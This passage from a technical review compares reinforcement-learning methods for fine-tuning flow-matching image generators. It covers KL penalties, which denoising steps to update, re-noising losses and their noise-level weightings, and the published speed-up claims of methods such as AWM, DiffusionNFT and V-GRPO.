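where $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's velocity and $\lambda(t)$ is the same factor that makes late gradients large. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal steps, a given change in velocity costs 81 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The penalty therefore protects texture much more strongly than layout.

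If a trainer updates only early steps and calculates the penalty only on those steps, the same coefficient restrains the model much less than it would in full training. Late steps can still change through the shared weights without being penalized. A developer who switches from full to early updating will probably need to retune the coefficient.

When every step has noise, the sum of the expected penalties limits how far the distribution of finished images can move. Adding noise only within a window of steps loses this guarantee, because the penalty formula divides by the amount of noise and has no finite value at a deterministic step. A trainer can still compare the two velocities directly at steps outside the window, but running the network and backpropagating there takes back some of the time saved by skipping those steps.

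With the penalty, Liu and colleagues also needed longer training to reach the same reward, and some prompts still led to reward exploitation. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out because removing it made little difference to performance. The two findings are compatible if performance means reward, since Liu and colleagues reached nearly the same reward either way and saw the difference in image quality and diversity.

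Neupane and colleagues found that the penalty reduced exploitation, but that iADD balanced reward and diversity better without it. They made this comparison properly, measuring diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed Inception Score of 1.285.

### Other remedies treat part of the problem

In the DanceGRPO experiments, training FLUX with two rewards raised its GenEval score to 0.687, while training with one lowered it to 0.561. However, the run with two rewards gained only 57% as much on HPS-v2.1, so part of the benefit may have come from optimizing that reward less strongly. The usual scorers also rate each image separately, so adding more of them doesn't reward the model for producing varied images, though it can correct a bias toward oily skin.

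Early stopping limits the damage but also reduces the gain. Updating a few random steps for a fixed number of iterations may unintentionally have the same effect. Early stopping can't improve the trade-off, and Liu and colleagues conclude from their training curves that it isn't equivalent to a KL penalty, which can preserve quality at the full reward. Early stopping works best if the developer tracks diversity as well as held-out scores, since those scores kept rising during the collapse on PickScore.

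*MixGRPO* attributes exploitation mainly to the reward model and less to the training algorithm. This is partly right, because a scorer that penalised oily skin would remove the incentive to produce it. But the scorer doesn't fully explain the side effects, which differed greatly between the paper's own HPS-v2.1 runs even though they used the same scorer. The same was true of the two GenEval runs by Liu and colleagues, which ended with equal rewards.

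A better scorer wouldn't solve the diversity problem. If one picture of a dog washing dishes scores 0.40 and another scores 0.39, a model trained only to maximise reward does best by producing the first every time, however accurate the scores are. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution roughly multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two pictures with nearly equal rewards keep nearly the same relative probability as before training.

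## Do other ways of cutting the cost make the choice of steps unnecessary?

Other ways of reducing computation make the choice of steps less important, but not unnecessary. A trainer can shorten the denoising chain, or ignore the recorded chain and train on noisy copies of finished images. Both can save more computation than skipping updates does. But a shortened chain still has steps to choose from, and training on noisy copies still requires choosing which noise levels to use and how heavily to weight them.

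### Shortening the chain

Liu and colleagues test Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40 denoising steps but train it with ten. In runs without a KL penalty, cutting the denoising steps during training from 40 to ten made training more than four times as fast on object placement, legible text and PickScore, without changing the final reward. Cutting them to five gave no consistent further speed-up and sometimes slowed training.

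Using ten steps cuts the network evaluations to a quarter in both the rollout and the update, so we would expect about a fourfold speed-up if the model learned as much from each image as before. Skipping the updates for some steps can't match this, because the rollout still has to run every step.

The colour drift and blur in ten-step images do no harm if they lower every reward in a group by the same amount. But blur could hide the differences that a reward depends on, which may be why five steps didn't help.

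With a KL penalty, the models trained on ten steps roughly kept their original DeQA score, which measures visible distortion, so they can still make good images in 40 steps. Liu and colleagues give no DeQA scores for a model trained on 40 steps, so we can't tell whether it would have scored better.

Training can combine a shorter chain with a subset or a noise window. The table uses the FLUX timings from *MixGRPO*, about 3.7 seconds per rollout step and 14.1 seconds per updated step. It also uses the earlier estimate that progress per weight update is proportional to $\sqrt{K/n}$, for $K$ updated steps out of $n$ noisy ones.

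| Rollout steps | Updated steps | Seconds per iteration | Relative early progress per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All 25 | 447 | 1.0 |
| 25 | Random 4 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 25 | Window of 4 | 150 | 3.0 |
| 10 | All 10 | 179 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Random 4 | 94 | 3.0 |
| 10 | Window of 4 | 94 | 4.8 |

These are new estimates, and they assume that ten-step images give equally reliable rewards. If they do, shortening the chain saves much more computation than updating four random steps, and updating only a window of steps is still useful afterwards.

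### Training on re-noised images

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), by Xue and colleagues (a different team from DanceGRPO's), doesn't train on the recorded chain at all. The trainer keeps only the finished image $x_0$ and its advantage $A$. It picks a noise level $t$, draws fresh noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two into $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. The loss is then

$$A\,w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2,$$

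where $w(t)$ is a weight for each noise level. This is the pretraining loss, applied to the model's own images and multiplied by the advantage.

The sampler no longer needs step probabilities, so the trainer can use an ODE solver or any other kind. The number of noise levels trained also doesn't depend on the number of sampling steps. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues used 14 sampling steps and trained on six noise levels per image.

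Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, arrived at a similar update by a different route. They convert each reward to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that scores the average for its prompt. With $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the loss is

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^- - v\rVert^2,$$

$$v_\theta^{+} = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_\theta^{-} = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}).$$

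Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made the images, and $\beta$ is a constant. Differentiating with respect to $v_\theta$ gives

$$2\beta\bigl[(2r-1)(v_{\text{old}}-v) + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})\bigr].$$

The first term has the same form as AWM's gradient, with $2r-1$ as the advantage. The second term pulls the network back towards the old model, regardless of the reward. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradients of several other reward-training methods, including Flow-GRPO, also split into a reward term and a pull towards a reference.

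Xue and colleagues explain the speed of re-noising by the quality of the training target. When a trainer updates a recorded step from noise level $t$ to $s$, the target is the next latent, which still contains random noise. A re-noised image gives a target based on the clean image. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one has extra variance in each dimension of

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\left[t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\right]}.$$

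At $t=0.5$, this comes to 3.2 for a step size of 0.1, 8.1 for 0.05 and 18 for 0.025. Halving the step size more than doubles the extra variance of one step. This adds little noise to the gradient if the trainer updates every step, because it then has twice as many terms to average. But if the trainer updates a fixed number of steps, the gradient gets noisier, which is another reason to shorten the chain before choosing a subset.

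To test the theory, Xue and colleagues pretrained small image models on both kinds of target, and the noisy targets gave consistently worse images. That supports the variance argument, but it doesn't show how much of AWM's advantage in reward training comes from cleaner targets.

Re-noising isn't automatically stable. Tang and colleagues (2026), in *V-GRPO*, found that a simple version failed on FLUX, and they suspect that the size of the loss varies too much between noise levels. They made three changes:

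- All images from one prompt use the same noise levels and the same noise draws, which makes their losses comparable (Flash-GRPO shares its noisy step for a similar reason).
- The trainer divides the noise range into equal intervals and draws one level from each.
- Each loss is divided by the typical size of its error.

Removing either of the first two changes destabilised FLUX, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still worked with any one of them removed. A trainer that updates recorded steps could use the second change by drawing one step from each part of the chain. If the parts have equal numbers of steps, every step is still equally likely to be selected and the gradient stays unbiased.

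### The claimed speed-ups

The published comparisons use different units and different baselines.

| Method | Model | Task | Claimed speed-up | Compared with | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Four single-reward tasks | 3 to 25 | Flow-GRPO | "Efficiency" |
| AWM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 16.5 | Flow-GRPO | GPU-hours |
| AWM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 19.1 | Flow-GRPO | GPU-hours |
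| AWM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 34.7 | Flow-GRPO | GPU-hours |
| AWM | FLUX | Legible text | 8.5 | Flow-GRPO | GPU-hours |
| AWM | FLUX | PickScore | 6.8 | Flow-GRPO | GPU-hours |
| V-GRPO | FLUX | Four rewards | 2 | MixGRPO | Iterations |
| V-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Several rewards in five stages | 3 | DiffusionNFT | Gradient steps |

The comparisons with Flow-GRPO probably overstate the benefit of re-noising, because on Stable Diffusion, DiffusionNFT and AWM also train without classifier-free guidance, which saves an extra network evaluation at each step. AWM's speed-ups are much smaller on FLUX, which has guidance built in and needs no extra evaluation. A policy-gradient trainer can also drop guidance, as in the faster Flow-GRPO settings.

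The measured speed-up also depends on the strength of the baseline. Zheng and colleagues made their own comparison with Flow-GRPO, in which DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 steps and Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The AWM paper doesn't say who ran its baseline. On Stable Diffusion, that baseline reached 0.89 for legible text and 23.01 on PickScore, below the 0.92 and 23.31 that Liu and colleagues reported with a KL penalty. For GenEval, the paper gives an eightfold speed-up in its opening figure but a 16.5-fold speed-up in its results. AWM went on to reach 0.96 for text after 58 GPU-hours, so it seems clearly faster, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

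V-GRPO's comparison with MixGRPO is more useful here because both methods make four gradient evaluations per image on FLUX. V-GRPO averaged 1.42 across the four rewards after 150 iterations, and MixGRPO averaged 1.41 after 300. Tang and colleagues took MixGRPO's scores from the MixGRPO paper and compared the methods by iterations rather than training time. Each V-GRPO iteration needs slightly fewer network evaluations, but it runs the training passes at 32-bit precision, which could make them slower. After 300 iterations, V-GRPO led by 0.005 on HPS-v2.1, which could easily be chance. Its lead of about 0.10 on ImageReward is more convincing.

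The comparison with DiffusionNFT also uses copied scores. V-GRPO took 580 gradient steps to reach an average of 1.71 over eight measures, and DiffusionNFT took about 1,700. But the aesthetic score makes up 44% of that average because of its large scale, and the average doesn't show that V-GRPO scored lower on GenEval (0.91 against 0.94). The saving in compute may be more than threefold, since V-GRPO trained on about seven noise levels per image and DiffusionNFT on 40.

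### Choosing steps becomes choosing weights

Training on re-noised images still requires choosing how many noise levels to use for each image. In Tang and colleagues' FLUX experiments, training didn't converge with two levels, worked with four, and improved only slightly with eight. Xue and colleagues got a better final GenEval score with six levels than with four. These numbers are close to the window sizes that work for recorded steps.

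The trainer must also choose how to distribute those noise levels. Ma and colleagues point out that drawing a noise level twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. They also show that predicting the noise, the velocity or the clean image amounts to weighting the same velocity error differently.

Recorded steps have an implicit weight as well. For the standard SDE that Xue and colleagues analyse, the average log-probability of one small step is

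$$-\Delta t\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2$$

plus terms that don't depend on the network. This follows from their result that a recorded step and a re-noised image give the same average gradient up to a factor that depends on $t$. The table shows how much weight each loss puts on an early noise level compared with a late one.

| Training loss | Weight on velocity error | Weight at $t=0.9$ divided by weight at $t=0.1$ |
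|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on recorded steps | $(1-t)/t$ | 1/81 |
| Noise prediction | $(1-t)^2$ | 1/81 |
| Velocity prediction | $1$ | 1 |
| AWM's main setting | $t$ | 9 |
| Clean-image prediction | $t^2$ | 81 |

Updating only some of the recorded steps therefore also weights them, with skipped steps given a weight of zero. Skipping late steps partly offsets the heavy weight the policy gradient puts on them.

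In theory, $(1-t)/t$ is also the weight to use for approximating the likelihood of an image, but Xue and colleagues found that weights of $1$ and $t$ worked better in practice. V-GRPO predicts the clean image, but it divides each loss by the size of its error, which brings the weight back to roughly $t$.

Ma and colleagues trained on six rewards for small images and found that no single weighting suits every reward. They matched the initial size of the loss across most of these runs, so that a weighting couldn't score higher just by making larger updates. The choice of weighting can also determine whether training works at all. An earlier re-noising method had damaged image quality, but in their experiments switching from equal weights to the clean-image weighting largely fixed this for several rewards. However, they ranked the weightings by each run's best validation score, which can hide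 a collapse later in training.

*ReCAST* builds on DiffusionNFT and gives each reward its own weighting. Suppose two rewards count equally overall and there are two noise levels. ReCAST could assign these weights:

| Reward | Early | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine detail | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find the weights, ReCAST takes images from a stronger generator, adds noise, and has the current model denoise them. If the resulting images still score well on prompt alignment after heavy noise, the layout that survived the noise already determines most of that reward. ReCAST measures how much better each reward distinguishes good images as the noise decreases, and gives the reward more weight at the noise levels where this improvement is largest.

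ReCAST improved held-out scores with both sets of rewards, each tested with five different balances, and with one set it also raised the training rewards. Because it gives every noise level the same fixed total weight, it can't show whether early levels should get more training than late ones.

### Scoring without a full rollout

*iGRPO* replaces the rollout with a one-step estimate of the reward at each denoising step. For a flow model, the simplest estimate of the finished image is

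$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t),$$

which takes one network evaluation. Scoring this estimate gives each step its own reward, so the trainer doesn't have to share a final score between steps.

Scoring a one-step estimate of the final image at each trained step could remove the minimum compute that a full rollout requires. Training on fewer steps would then reduce compute nearly in proportion, because each step needs its own estimate, decoding and reward call. The choice of steps would still matter, since a one-step estimate from an early latent averages over many possible images and may be too blurry to score reliably.

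*iGRPO* claims to converge 10.2 times as fast as Flow-GRPO and reach higher final quality. Its abstract doesn't say whether the speedup is measured in iterations or hours, so it can't be compared directly with AWM's.

### When the generator has only a few steps

Some newer models make an image in one to four steps. They predict the average velocity over a long interval, whereas an ordinary flow model predicts the velocity at one point. On the FLUX timings, updating one step of a four-step chain instead of all four would save about 42 seconds per iteration, compared with 297 seconds for updating four steps instead of 25. The percentage saving is still large, but if the steps are equal, each covers about a quarter of the noise range, so skipping three leaves most of the range without direct training.

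Ordinary methods also need some adaptation before they work well on these models. Lin and colleagues trained a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT, using the average velocity where each method expects the velocity at one point. All three had lower best scores on GenEval2, a held-out benchmark, than the versions adapted to average velocities. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) similarly adapts DiffusionNFT alone.

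In Lin and colleagues' tests, sampling the trained models with more steps did not consistently improve results, so a developer can't rely on the benefit that Flow-GRPO gets from training with ten steps and testing with 40. Using a few-step model avoids most of the rollout computation, but the developer still has to choose which noise intervals to train.

### When updating a subset still makes sense

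Updating only some steps makes sense when a team already has a working policy-gradient trainer and updates take up most of the training time. In TRL, this requires changing only one setting. The team should first shorten the rollout until the rewards become unreliable, and then try a noise window. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rewards seem to become unreliable somewhere between ten steps and five.

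Training only a subset of steps also suits systems that treat part of the chain differently, such as robot controllers that keep the early steps frozen. It is a reasonable choice for large video models too, because one-step training has worked for LongCat-Video, while the speed-ups for AWM, DiffusionNFT and V-GRPO were reported on image models.

For a new image project, re-noising is probably the better starting point. A reasonable first setting would be four to six noise levels per image, one from each part of the range, with a weight of about $t$. A reward for fine detail may need more weight on low noise levels.
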